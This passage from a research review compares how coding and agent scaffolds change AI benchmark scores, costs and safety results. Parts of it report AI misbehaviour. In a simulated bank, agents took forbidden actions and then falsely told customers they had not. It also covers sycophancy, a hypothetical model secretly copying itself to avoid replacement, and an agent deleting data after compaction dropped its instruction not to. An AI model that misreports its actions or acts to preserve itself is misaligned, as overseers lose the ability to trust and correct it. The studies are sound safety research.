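Both models average 65, so the model part, which is the variance of their averages, is 0. The scaffold averages are each 2 points from 65, so the scaffold part is 4. If scaffolds affected both models equally, each model would score 63 in scaffold 1 and 67 in scaffold 2. Every actual score differs from these values by 3 points, so the interaction is 9. Model B leads by 6 points in scaffold 1 and model A leads by 6 in scaffold 2, so a leaderboard that used only one scaffold would give a clear ranking that the other scaffold reverses. The same arithmetic works for any score, including scores on safety tests, which scaffolds also change.

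Zhang and colleagues claim that the scaffold and interaction parts together exceed the model part. In the example, they total 13 and the model part is 0. But the interaction depends on both the model and the scaffold, so it could equally be added to the model part, which would then exceed the scaffold part by 9 to 4. Counting it with the scaffold is therefore an unfair way to decide which matters more. It makes sense for their narrower point that when the interaction is large, a ranking of models from one undisclosed scaffold is unreliable.

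In their own experiment, the answer doesn't depend on this choice. They ran three models in three scaffolds on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, twice each:

| | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

The minimal scaffold kept the whole history and didn't retry failed tools. The improved one shortened the history, offered fewer tools and retried failures. The full one also checked the agent's work at each step and could return to an earlier state. The scaffold accounts for 16.7 of the total variance of 19.0, the model for 0.6 and their interaction for 1.8. Zhang and colleagues report that scaffold variance is 7.8 times model variance, with the interaction included in both figures.

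The design favoured this result, because the team deliberately chose three models that scored within a point of each other on a coding leaderboard and deliberately made the minimal scaffold bare. Leaving out the minimal scaffold still gives 6.7 for the scaffold against 0.3 for the model, so its bareness doesn't fully explain the result. The ranking reversals are weaker evidence. Zhang and colleagues count six in nine comparisons, but three of the six depend on a half-point lead, which is one solved attempt out of 200.

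When models differ more in ability, the choice of model usually matters most. In *Model or Scaffold?*, Bulut (2026) analysed 166 public runs on SWE-bench Verified with a statistical method from educational testing, treating agents as pupils and tasks as exam questions. Across all the runs, Bulut attributed 53% of the variation in ability to the model, 38% to the scaffold and 9% to the pairing of the two. However, 93 of the 111 models appeared in only one scaffold, which makes the effects of model and scaffold nearly impossible to separate. In the 35 runs where models and scaffolds overlapped enough to separate these effects, the model's share rose to 81%, though this estimate is rough, with an interval from 54% to 93%.

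Two more grids can be split in a similar way. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) ran three open-weight models in three scaffolds on 642 programming tasks. *PolyWorkBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran eight models in four scaffolds on 67 mixed-language workplace tasks, such as contract reviews and production reports.

| Data | Model | Scaffold | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
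| SWE-bench Verified, three closely matched models | 3% | 88% | 9% |
| SWE-bench Verified, overlapping public runs | 81% | 14% | 5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks), public runs | 88% | 8% | 4% |
| SWE-Bench Pro V2 | 80% | 9% | 11% |
| PolyWorkBench | 44% | 18% | 38% |

The rows use different scales, so only the broad pattern is comparable. The SWE-Bench Pro V2 row also leaves out differences between tasks and between runs, which make up 97% of the variation in whether an agent solved a given task.

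Zhang and colleagues wrote that this kind of analysis would be in tension with their claim if it consistently found less variation from scaffolds than from models. Bulut's results show this pattern, but they cover models of very different strength, which the claim excludes, so both findings can hold. Someone choosing between a strong model and a weak one should look at the model first, but when two models score about the same, a better scaffold may help more than the choice of model.

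On PolyWorkBench, whether the scaffold or the model has the larger share depends on how the interaction between them is counted. The scaffold's share is 56% if it includes the interaction, and the model's is 82% if the interaction is counted there instead. Some of the interaction is probably random variation, since each score comes from a single run.

### Why some gaps are large and others vanish

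Some of the largest gaps between scaffolds come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which tests agents on several benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues report that on a small version of SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of tasks in SWE-agent and 34% in HAL's general-purpose scaffold. GPT-5 solved 46% in SWE-agent and 12% in HAL's scaffold. SWE-agent is designed for repairing code, so these gaps may mostly reflect how well each scaffold suits the task.

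On PolyWorkBench, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.923 in Claude Code and 0.698 in Codex, while GLM-5.1 scored between 0.781 and 0.790 in all four scaffolds. These scores come from the best of three runs. Taking the best attempt at each task across the runs instead narrows the gap for Opus 4.8 from 0.225 to 0.141. Part of the gap therefore came from tasks that Opus 4.8 could do in Codex, but not every time.

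Opus 4.8 did best in its own company's scaffold, as might be expected, especially if the company trained it on that scaffold's tools. But GPT-5.5 scored higher in Hermes than in OpenAI's Codex, and Opus 4.7 did about as well in Hermes as in Claude Code.

A scaffold can also look worse than it is because it is poorly connected to the benchmark. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites an experiment in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a complete one.

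A small gap between scaffolds may be due to chance, because running the same agent twice also gives different results. Liu and Han ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, and repeated many of the runs without changing anything. On the 45 hardest usable tasks in SWE-bench Verified, repeating a run typically changed the outcome of 13% of tasks. Switching scaffolds also changed 13%, while switching models changed 26%. Most of the changes cancelled out in the overall success rate, and no scaffold led consistently across the seven models.

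This doesn't rule out moderate effects, because an experiment with only 45 tasks would detect a true difference of 13 points about half the time. Four of the models also ran on a larger set of about 445 tasks, enough to detect a difference of 5 points four times in five. Liu and Han could rule out a difference of more than 5 points in eight of twelve comparisons on that set.

They also found two larger differences. OpenCode trailed the other scaffolds by 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B, but led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks. OpenCode probably trailed with Qwen because it doesn't ask a model to continue a reply that reaches the output limit. 34 of the Qwen runs ended this way, and 33 of them failed. With a higher limit, successes on the affected tasks rose from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts, though that improvement could be chance. Someone reading OpenCode's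 code could find the missing step, but to predict the effect they would also need to know how often a particular model writes such long replies.

Picking the best of several runs would raise an agent's score even if every run used the same scaffold. This complicates a result from CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce published research from its code. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports that picking the best scaffold for each task after the fact would bring both Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 to 100%, and infers that scaffolds change which tasks a model can solve. When Liu and Han looked for tasks that one scaffold reliably won with the two Qwen models, they found 12 cases where only one of the two scaffolds being compared solved the task in each of two runs. The same scaffold won both times in 5 of those cases, and the winner changed in the other 7.

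### Similar scores at different costs

Changing the scaffold can affect cost much more than success. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks, making 300 runs in all. The tasks included fixing bugs, compiling software, training small models and solving puzzles. Each run was limited to 15 minutes, and the system prompts were nearly identical.

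| | Solved: Qwen 3.6 Plus | Solved: MiniMax M2.5 | Tokens per solved task: Qwen | Tokens per solved task: MiniMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 38% | 28,000 | 37,000 |
| OpenHands | 50% | 46% | 841,000 | 843,000 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 46% | 1,148,000 | 1,547,000 |

For the same model, success rates differ between scaffolds by 0 to 8 percentage points. With 50 tasks, even the 8-point gap is barely distinguishable from chance. Token use differs by a factor of about 40 between Goose and OpenCode. Tokens per solved task include the tokens from failed runs, so they reflect what a user would pay for each success.

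That factor is probably too high. Goose's totals average roughly 750 tokens per turn with Qwen, against about 26,000 for OpenCode. If Goose resends the system prompt and history at each turn, as scaffolds normally do, 750 seems far too few, so its counter may leave out repeated text. Vats and Golev say differences in token accounting may contribute to the gap, but they consider the ratio robust because it uses totals. The comparison between OpenCode and OpenHands is more reliable, since the researchers counted tokens the same way for both. With Qwen, OpenCode used 1.4 times as many tokens per solved task as OpenHands, and with MiniMax it used 1.8 times as many.

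OpenCode took only slightly more turns than Goose, so the number of turns doesn't explain these differences. But OpenCode had about two turns per task in which the agent neither changed a file nor ran a new command, compared with 0.2 to 0.3 for Goose. The user waits for those turns and pays to resend the context, although the model may be doing useful reasoning in them.

Liu and Han calculated costs from the providers' list prices. With Claude Opus 5.5 on the hard tasks, the most expensive scaffold cost 8% more per run than the cheapest. With GLM-5.3-Flash, the most expensive scaffold cost three to four times as much as the cheapest. With that model, Claude Code succeeded in 41 of 90 attempts and OpenCode in 36, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Claude Code cost 4.28 yuan per solved task and OpenCode cost 1.36.

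They trace the differences to the text sent at every step, the history each scaffold keeps, and the number of steps. Claude Code's system prompt and tool descriptions take 16,600 tokens, compared with 7,000 for OpenCode and 800 for mini-SWE-agent. But with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens of the three, because it took 141 steps, compared with 104 for Claude Code, and kept its full history, which grew with each step. Reading the code reveals the length of the opening text but not the number of steps, which depends on the model.

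Dan and colleagues also found that the scaffold's effect on token use depends on the model. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent, while GLM-5.3 used between 3.5 and 3.7 million in every scaffold.

Using fewer tokens doesn't always lower the cost. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, moving Kimi K2.6 from the minimal to the improved scaffold cut its token use by 28% but raised its cost by 25%. One possible reason is that shortening the history loses some of the savings from prompt caching.

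### How runs fail

Vats and Golev also sorted the failures by how each run ended. The first number in each cell is for Qwen and the second for MiniMax.

| End of the failed run | Goose | OpenCode | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent stopped without declaring success | 20, 15 | 15, 16 | 3, 1 |
| Agent declared success, but the tests failed | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 6, 8 |
| Turn limit | 1, 8 | No turn limit | 6, 6 |
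| Time limit | 3, 7 | 5, 10 | 5, 6 |
| Crash or faulty set-up | 3, 3 | 5, 2 | 5, 8 |

The pattern is broadly similar for both models, which suggests that the scaffold causes it. Vats and Golev conclude that Goose reports when it is stuck, OpenHands tends to accept wrong solutions, and users can trust OpenCode when it reports success.

The sorting rules may have produced much of this. A run counts as declaring success only if the agent formally signals that it has finished. OpenCode normally ends a run when a reply contains no tool call, so a confident but wrong final answer would probably be counted in the first row. The zeros for OpenCode therefore don't show that its reports of success are reliable. Its most common failure was also to stop early, although Vats and Golev emphasise its timeouts.

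*Failure as a Process* (2026) looked at the mistakes inside failed runs, using seven models in three scaffolds. In all 21 pairings, errors in how the agent used information were the most common cause, accounting for 44 to 80% of failures. The two studies are compatible if scaffolds mainly affect how a failing run ends and the original mistake is similar across scaffolds.

### Which parts of a scaffold matter

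Comparing whole products can't show which part caused a difference. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore built one scaffold and changed its planning, tools and context management while keeping the basic loop the same. They tested three sizes of Nvidia's Nemotron-3 and one Mistral model on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.1. Each model ran in 22 settings on each benchmark, for a total of 176: five methods of managing context at four window sizes, plus one setting without planning and one with only a shell tool.

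For planning, the scaffold gave the model a task list that it could update and showed it the list at every turn. The list kept weaker models working long enough to attempt an edit, which raised both success rates and costs. Stronger models succeeded about as often without the list. For them, it mainly cut unnecessary checks after an edit, which saved money.

The effect of the tools also depended on the model. Models that were poor at shell commands did better with separate tools for reading, searching and editing, while those that were good at them did well with the shell alone and cost much less, partly because they could combine several operations in one call. The shell-only version also lacked some automatic checks on edits, so the two versions differed in more than the number of tools.

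Context management helped most when the context window was small, within a tested range of 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. Most of the benefit came from preventing runs from ending because the context was full. The most efficient method first replaced old tool results with short markers and wrote a summary only if the context was still too long. Giving the models a tool to recover the deleted results didn't improve accuracy, because they rarely called it.

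Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Model*, tested similar parts on much larger tasks. They added the parts one at a time to mini-SWE-agent and had two strong models write whole programs from scratch in the ProgramBench benchmark.

| Addition | Qwen3.7-Max | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| File tools | +4.6 points | +3.5 points |
| Sub-agents designed for this kind of task | +5.9 | +4.5 |
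| Context compression | −4.9 | −3.9 |
| Everything together | +7.4 | +6.2 |

General-purpose sub-agents, for jobs such as "architecture design", lowered both models' scores. Specialised sub-agents had narrower jobs, such as comparing the new program's behaviour with the original's. All the additions together raised scores more than any single one did, but by less than the sum of their separate gains.

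The harm from compression seems to conflict with the results of Fan and colleagues, but Hu and colleagues allowed 350,000 tokens before compressing the history, so their agents were less likely to run out of room. Hu and colleagues suggest that compression removed details the agent needed later. The runs were also shorter with compression, falling from 104 steps to 62 with Qwen and from 142 to 54 with DeepSeek, so the agents may have stopped before finishing the program.

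### Whether scaffold effects shrink as models improve

Older results on SWE-bench Verified suggest that scaffolds matter less for stronger models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 33.6% and 53.6% depending on the scaffold, while leaderboard scores for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6%. However, the second range combines two models and omits the 67.6% that Hu and colleagues list for Opus 4 in mini-SWE-agent. With that score included, Opus 4 alone varied by at least 5.6 points.

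Scores near the top of a benchmark also have less room to differ. Comparing failures is one way to allow for this. Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed 30% fewer tasks with its best scaffold than with its worst, and Opus 4 failed 17% fewer with the better of those two scaffolds. The effect is still smaller for Opus 4 on this measure, though the gap between the best and worst scaffolds also tends to widen as people try more of them.

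Comparing the same scaffolds across models is cleaner. Hu and colleagues report that OpenHands beat mini-SWE-agent by 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and by 5.5 with Claude 4 Sonnet. But the first figure depends on a mini-SWE-agent score of 52.8%, and Bulut excluded a run with that score because its detailed results file marks about 90% of the tasks as unsolved. The score may be right and the file damaged, but we can't confirm the score from that file.

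Hu and colleagues ran OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent on 300 bug reports and feature requests. OpenCode's lead fell from about 6 points with the weakest Qwen model to 2.7 with the strongest. By Liu and Han's estimates, a change of that size could easily be due to chance. The lead did not shrink steadily across the DeepSeek models, although it was only 0.6 points with the strongest.

The pattern reversed on ProgramBench, where only the newest models gained consistently from OpenCode. Qwen3.7-Max gained 8.8 points and DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained 7.3. Hu and colleagues suggest that strong models need little help with bug fixing because it follows a fairly fixed procedure that they may have practised in training. Writing a whole program leaves more for a scaffold to organise, but a weak model may be unable to use the scaffold's help.

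METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, checked whether using simple scaffolds made it underestimate what models can do. It measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in a plain reason-and-act loop, then repeatedly resampled the results to estimate the uncertainty. Claude Code gave the longer time horizon in 50.7% of the samples. With GPT-5, Codex beat METR's own Triframe, which generates several possible actions and has the model rate them, in only 14.5% of samples. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result.

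METR's tasks have no user, whereas developers usually work alongside Claude Code and Codex. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering to do more work, though no user was there to reply. METR had also seen no major improvement in earlier tests, which began with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in April 2025. The effect was therefore small throughout METR's tests and did not shrink over time.

Results from newer models are also mixed on whether stronger models depend less on the scaffold. On SWE-Bench Pro V2, the spread between scaffolds was 0.9 points for GLM-5.3 and 1.7 for Kimi K3, but 7.5 for Inkling, the weakest of the three. That fits the idea, although the two stronger models were already solving about 96% of the tasks or more, which left little room for the scaffold to matter. On PolyWorkBench, the gap between the best and worst scaffold instead grew with the newer model, from 0.188 for Claude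 Opus 4.7 to 0.225 for Opus 4.8, and from 0.009 for GLM-5.1 to 0.064 for GLM-5.2. In both cases the newer model had the higher best score, so a user who kept the wrong scaffold would have missed more of what the new model could do.

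## How the scaffold changes safety and rule-following

The experiments in the previous section mostly measured how many tasks the agent solved. Researchers can also keep the model fixed, change the scaffold, and measure whether the agent gives biased answers, flatters the user or breaks a rule. The same scaffold can reduce one of these problems and worsen another, and whether it helps or hurts sometimes depends on the model.

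### The same safety questions in three scaffolds

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) gave six models the same 2,617 test questions, both directly and in three scaffolds. After exclusions, this produced 60,112 scored answers. The models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V3.2 and Mistral Large 2.

The questions came from four benchmarks. BBQ tests for bias with questions about short passages describing people. Some passages don't contain the answer, and for those the right choice is "unknown". TruthfulQA has questions that invite common misconceptions. XSTest and OR-Bench, which Gringras combined into one benchmark, test whether a model refuses dangerous requests while answering harmless ones that sound dangerous. In the sycophancy benchmark, a user states their views and then asks for an opinion, and the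 model passes if it doesn't simply agree.

One scaffold was a reason-and-act loop with a calculator, a scratchpad and a tool for searching the question's text. Another called the same model a second time, as a critic, to check the draft answer for unsafe, biased, sycophantic or false content, and the model could then revise the answer once. In the third, called map-reduce, the model split the question into sub-questions, answered each in a separate call, and combined the answers in a last call.

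| Change from direct use, in percentage points | Reason-and-act | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four benchmarks | −0.8 | −0.8 | −7.3 |
| BBQ | −0.2 | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| TruthfulQA | +0.6 | +4.1 | −19.3 |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | −5.2 | −0.5 | +6.7 |
| Sycophancy | +0.3 | +2.1 | +0.2 |

With direct use, 75.9% of answers were safe. Map-reduce lowered this to 68.6%, or one more unsafe answer for every 14 questions. The other two scaffolds had overall effects smaller than 2 percentage points, which Gringras had set in advance as the smallest change that could plausibly affect a decision to deploy a model.

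The critic's overall effect is small because larger effects cancel out. On BBQ, accuracy with the critic fell from 84.9% to 67.9% on questions whose passage contained the answer, but rose slightly on those whose passage didn't. A critic that looks for bias may push the model towards "unknown" even when the passage gives the answer.

In a follow-up experiment by Gringras, the wording of the review prompt mattered much more than the extra model calls. The experiment compared several review scaffolds that all made four calls to the model but gave it different instructions. With mild instructions, every model's BBQ accuracy stayed within 4 points of its level without review. Instructions to check aggressively for bias lowered accuracy for all six models, by between 2.3 points (Opus 4.6) and 22 points (Mistral Large 2). The share of "unknown" answers to questions that the passage did answer rose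 from 9.4% to 31.6%. Aggressive checks for misconceptions, by contrast, raised every model's TruthfulQA score, in Llama 4's case by 18.7 points.

### Why splitting the question lowered scores

Suppose a BBQ passage mentions Robert and Margaret but doesn't say which of them forgot an appointment. The options are Robert, Margaret and "not answerable". In the map-reduce scaffold, the question would go through three stages:

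1. The model receives the whole question and writes sub-questions, perhaps "What do we know about Robert's memory?"
2. A separate call answers each sub-question. These calls, known as workers, don't receive the original question or its options.
3. A last call receives the workers' answers along with the original question and options, and makes the choice.

The workers aren't shown that "not answerable" is an option, so they may pass confident guesses about Robert and Margaret to the last call. Gringras logged 150 map-reduce runs to trace what happened to the answer options. Half the questions contained recognisable options when they entered the scaffold, but only 8 of the 423 worker calls did.

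Gringras measured the effect of this loss by adding the options to every worker's prompt, with a note to consider them, and rerunning 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA.

| Safe answers out of 200 | Direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 |
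| Llama 4 | 158 | 143 | 143 |

Restoring the options recovered nearly all the loss for Opus 4.6, about two-thirds for DeepSeek and Mistral, 40% for GPT-5.2 and none for Llama 4. The added note may have helped too, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the options. Longer reasoning doesn't seem to cause the loss. On a similar set of questions, a prompt to reason at length changed five models' scores by −0.4 to +5.5 points, while map-reduce lowered them by 5.5 to 30 points.

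A scaffold called "map-reduce" may or may not have this fault. In LangChain's version, the workers also receive the original question. On 50 BBQ questions with DeepSeek, that version scored 4 points lower than the same model without review, while Gringras's version scored 28 points lower. The code determines whether a worker receives the full question, so someone reading the two programs could find this difference.

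### Opposite effects on sycophancy

Map-reduce barely changed the average sycophancy score, but it had large effects on two of the five models tested. Gringras left out Gemini 3 Pro because a different version of Gemini had answered those questions.

| Answers that resisted the user's view | Direct | Map-reduce | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 |
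| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 |
| Llama 4 | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 |

Opus 4.6 leads Llama 4 in resistance to flattery by 38 points when the models are used directly, but by only 2.4 points in the map-reduce scaffold. A developer who chose Opus 4.6 for this resistance would therefore lose nearly all of its advantage in that scaffold.

One possible explanation is that some sub-questions repeat the user's opinions. If a user says they are conservative and asks about gun laws, the model might write a sub-question about what conservatives value, and the worker's answer would then favour the user's side. Opus 4.6 mentioned the user's politics, values or stated opinions in half of its sets of sub-questions, and Llama 4 did so in a quarter. Opus 4.6 resisted the user's view 18.7% of the time when its sub-questions mentioned these things and 46%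 of the time when they didn't.

Gringras looked for this pattern after seeing the results, and it can't be the whole explanation. DeepSeek mentioned the user's views most often, in 58% of cases, but lost only 4.2 points. If the explanation is partly right, the model writes the sub-questions, so the same scaffold code gives workers different material depending on which model it runs.

### How 0.5% of the variance can still matter

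Gringras reports that the type of scaffold explains only 0.5% of the variance in the results, while the choice of benchmark explains 15.1%. The drop of 7.3 points comes from the same data, though it may seem hard to reconcile with the 0.5%.

Each answer counts as 1 if it is safe and 0 if it isn't. When a share $p$ of answers is safe, their variance is $p(1-p)$. Here $p$ is about 0.74, so the variance is about 0.19. The four averages, for direct use and the three scaffolds, are 75.9%, 75.1%, 75.0% and 68.6%. Their mean is 73.65%, and the variance between them is

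$$\frac{0.0225^2 + 0.0145^2 + 0.0135^2 + 0.0505^2}{4} \approx 0.0009$$

That is a little under 0.5% of 0.19. Most of the variance lies between individual answers to different questions, so even a harmful scaffold explains little of it. If one scaffold gave 85% safe answers and another 65%, the choice between them would still explain only about 5%. (The variance shares in the previous section mostly came from average scores, so they aren't comparable with this one.)

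The 0.5% also leaves out effects that cancel out across models or benchmarks, such as the opposite changes in sycophancy. DeepSeek's TruthfulQA score differed by 47.5 points between its best and worst scaffolds, a figure that is much more useful to someone deploying DeepSeek than the average over six models.

### What the scores measure

Gringras warns that the map-reduce result doesn't by itself show that the models became less safe, because the format of a question also affects the score. In a separate experiment, five models answered 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. When the questions were open-ended instead of multiple-choice, the share of non-sycophantic answers rose from 33.7% to 53.3%, and BBQ scores rose from 94.3% to 99.2%. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 85.4% to 76.2%.

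Even these gaps may come partly from the scoring method, which changed along with the question format. A program read the chosen letter from each multiple-choice answer, while a language model judged the open-ended answers. The least sycophantic model also changed, from GPT-5.2 with multiple choice to Opus 4.6 with open-ended questions.

The measured effect also depends on how unreadable answers are counted. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, Opus 4.6 lost 14.7 points under map-reduce when unreadable answers counted as unsafe, and 10.7 points when Gringras left them out. Gringras also checked how five other findings, mostly about refusals, would have changed if a keyword search had judged the answers instead of a language model. The keyword search would have created, reversed or overstated four of the five.

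These tests also involve very little action. Only about a quarter of the reason-and-act runs used a tool, and no tool could affect anything outside the conversation. Measuring whether an agent follows rules when it acts requires a different kind of experiment.

### Bank rules in five scaffolds

In *The Harness Is the Model*, Huyut (2026) put agents in a simulated retail bank. They could take thirteen kinds of action, such as refunding a fee or transferring money, and the simulation carried out every request, even forbidden ones. The bank's manual contained rules based on European Union law. For example, a customer could withdraw from a consumer loan within 14 days, and an agent that suspected money laundering was not allowed to tell the customer that it had reported them.

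Four open-weight models each handled 156 cases in five scaffolds, for a total of 3,120 runs. In every case, the customer sent a scripted second message. If the right outcome was a refusal, the customer used this message to ask for an exception. A program scored each run from the log of actions and the messages the agent sent. A run counted as correct only if the agent did everything required and nothing forbidden.

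The basic scaffold was a tool loop with the whole manual in the system prompt. Three others each changed one thing. One replaced the manual with a tool for searching it, one added eighty harmless entries of customer history, and one had the same model review every action and message before it was carried out or sent. The fifth was a pipeline that looked up the relevant records in advance and had the model return a list of actions and a message in a single reply.

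| Correct cases | Pipeline | Tool loop | Manual by search | Long history | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepseek-v4-flash | 88.5% | 84.6% | 89.7% | 85.9% | 92.9% |
| deepseek-v4.1-flash | 88.5% | 88.5% | 87.8% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| qwen3.8-flash-next | 91.7% | 89.7% | 82.1% | 88.5% | 93.6% |
| gemma-4-31b | 93.6% | 92.3% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 92.3% |

Of the four, the Qwen model was the most compliant when it had a reviewer and the least compliant when it had to search the manual. Its compliance ranged from 82.1% to 93.6%, a difference of 18 of the 156 cases, which is more than chance would easily explain. The scaffold had no detectable effect on deepseek-v4.1-flash.

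A clear effect in one model and none in another doesn't establish that scaffolds affect the models differently. Huyut tested the difference directly and got p = 0.07, meaning that if the scaffolds affected all four models equally, differences at least this large would still appear about 7% of the time. Huyut calls the result suggestive rather than conclusive, which seems right.

The reviewer's benefit is better established. Across the four models, adding the reviewer reduced the share of runs with a violation from 9.6% to 6.4%, without making the agents noticeably more likely to withhold something the customer was entitled to. Runs with the reviewer used about 1.8 times as many input tokens. The reviewer didn't help with the 14-day withdrawal rule, where agents got about two-thirds of the cases right with or without it. This is probably because it miscounted the days in the same way the agents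 did. Huyut suggests using ordinary code to count the days.

The other changes had smaller effects. The long history raised violations from 9.6% to 11.1%. When the manual was available only by search, the overall increase in violations could have been due to chance. But violations were more common in runs where the search missed the relevant section (17.1%) than in runs where the search found it (10.3%).

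In 26% of the runs with a violation, the agent told the customer that it hadn't taken an action it had just taken. Typically, it processed a loan withdrawal after the deadline, then replied to the customer's second message that the deadline had passed and it couldn't process the withdrawal. Someone who read only the conversation would think that the agent had correctly refused.

The share was 41% in the pipeline, perhaps partly because the model wrote its list of actions before its message to the customer. In several runs, the model corrected its date calculation partway through the message, after it had already listed the withdrawal. Having the model do the calculation first might prevent some of these errors, though Huyut didn't test this. The scripted second message also assumed that the agent had refused, so it may have encouraged false denials.

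### Correcting a model's habits

After a model is trained, a scaffold's maker can also add instructions to correct its habits. These instructions don't change the model's weights, so a developer who runs the same model in another scaffold may need to write similar ones.

A newer model can also behave better on the same tasks. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was flagged about half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour.

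### A named safety lead in a team of agents

When several agents share a task, each may assume that safety is another agent's job. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had agents build a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to decide which goal to favour. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, so even a perfect program would have cost $1,480 per patient.

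The researchers compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, using the same Claude model for every agent in each comparison. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The difference was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and 4.7, 5 points with Opus 4.1, and 1 point with Sonnet 4.6.

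A language model then read the records of each run. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the complete program on real data, notice that it missed patients, and try to fix the problem. Single agents outperformed teams by 24 points on average, but the difference shrank to 4 once the researchers accounted for these three behaviours. That fits the idea that responsibility was spread too thinly, though a correlation can't prove it.

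Srinivasan and colleagues tried several ways to close the gap. A group chat, reviews of each programmer's work, and telling every programmer that they were responsible for safety didn't help reliably. These changes did better:

| Change to the team | Average gain in sepsis cases caught |
|---|---|
| The manager names one programmer as safety lead | 26 points |
| The manager writes a safety specification for everyone | 15 points |
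| Both | 32 points |

The safety lead was responsible for the whole program and could change any file. A reviewer could only send work back to the programmer who wrote it, which may be why the reviews helped less. The specification on its own didn't make the agents test more, but the researchers think it made each programmer more cautious.

The results varied on a second task, which involved a program that recommends news articles. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap between team and single agent, at 3 points, while the other models' gaps were between 12 and 17. Using both changes closed most of the gap for every model except Opus 4.6, which remained 8 points behind. The explanation about responsibility had less support on this task. All the models were from Anthropic. A higher safety score on these tasks also meant doing worse on the other goal, so the teams' choices weren't simply mistakes.

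### Whether questionnaire answers show how an agent will act

Many safety tests describe a situation to a model and ask what it would do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that the answers are a poor guide to what the same model will do in a scaffold. They point to four differences:

| | Questionnaire | Agent |
|---|---|---|
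| Inputs | A short description that highlights the moral question | A large amount of material, most of it irrelevant |
| Outputs | A choice from a few options | Sequences of tool calls |
| Interaction | One reply | Many steps, each affected by earlier results |
| Internal processing | The model alone | Planning, reasoning and memory that the scaffold organises |

For example, a questionnaire might tell a model that its company will replace it tomorrow and ask whether it would secretly copy itself. A real agent might learn of the replacement from one email among others about lunch plans and a fire safety policy. Nobody would ask it the question, and copying itself would take a series of commands, each of which might look harmless.

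The evidence on inputs from Gringras's experiment supports the argument, with a qualification. Removing the answer options or rewording a review prompt greatly changed the answers to the same questions, but the reason-and-act loop, which left the question intact, changed the overall score by less than a point. Putting a model in a scaffold doesn't change its answers much if it still receives essentially the same question, but an agent working through a company's email receives something very different.

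In the bank experiment, some agents denied what they had just done, which shows that an agent's words can be a poor guide to its actions. But Huyut didn't ask the models in advance what they would do. AgentHarm, a benchmark that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite, comes closer to comparing what models say they will do with what they do. Models that usually refused harmful requests in a chat often carried out the same requests in an agent scaffold.

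In the email experiment described earlier, the agent followed the instruction not to delete anything until compaction removed that instruction, so a single question at the start would not have revealed the problem. But a longer run doesn't always make an agent break rules. Huyut expected the tool loop to break rules about the order of steps, such as checking a customer's identity before disclosing a balance, but it broke none in the 144 runs that tested them.

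The case for internal processing is the weakest. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite a scaffold that raised a model's success rate on a number puzzle from about 7% to as much as 74%, but the puzzle tests ability rather than safety. When Gringras prompted models to reason at length, their scores changed little. Many current models also reason before they answer a questionnaire, so the difference in processing is smaller than it used to be.

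The best reply to the argument is that a questionnaire can be useful without predicting each action. Psychologists use personality questionnaires, which don't resemble daily life either, when the scores correlate with behaviour. If models that give safer answers also tend to act more safely, questionnaires are an easy way to compare them. Listing differences between a questionnaire and a deployed agent can't rule this out. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young describe the question as empirical and still open, and their evidence as preliminary.

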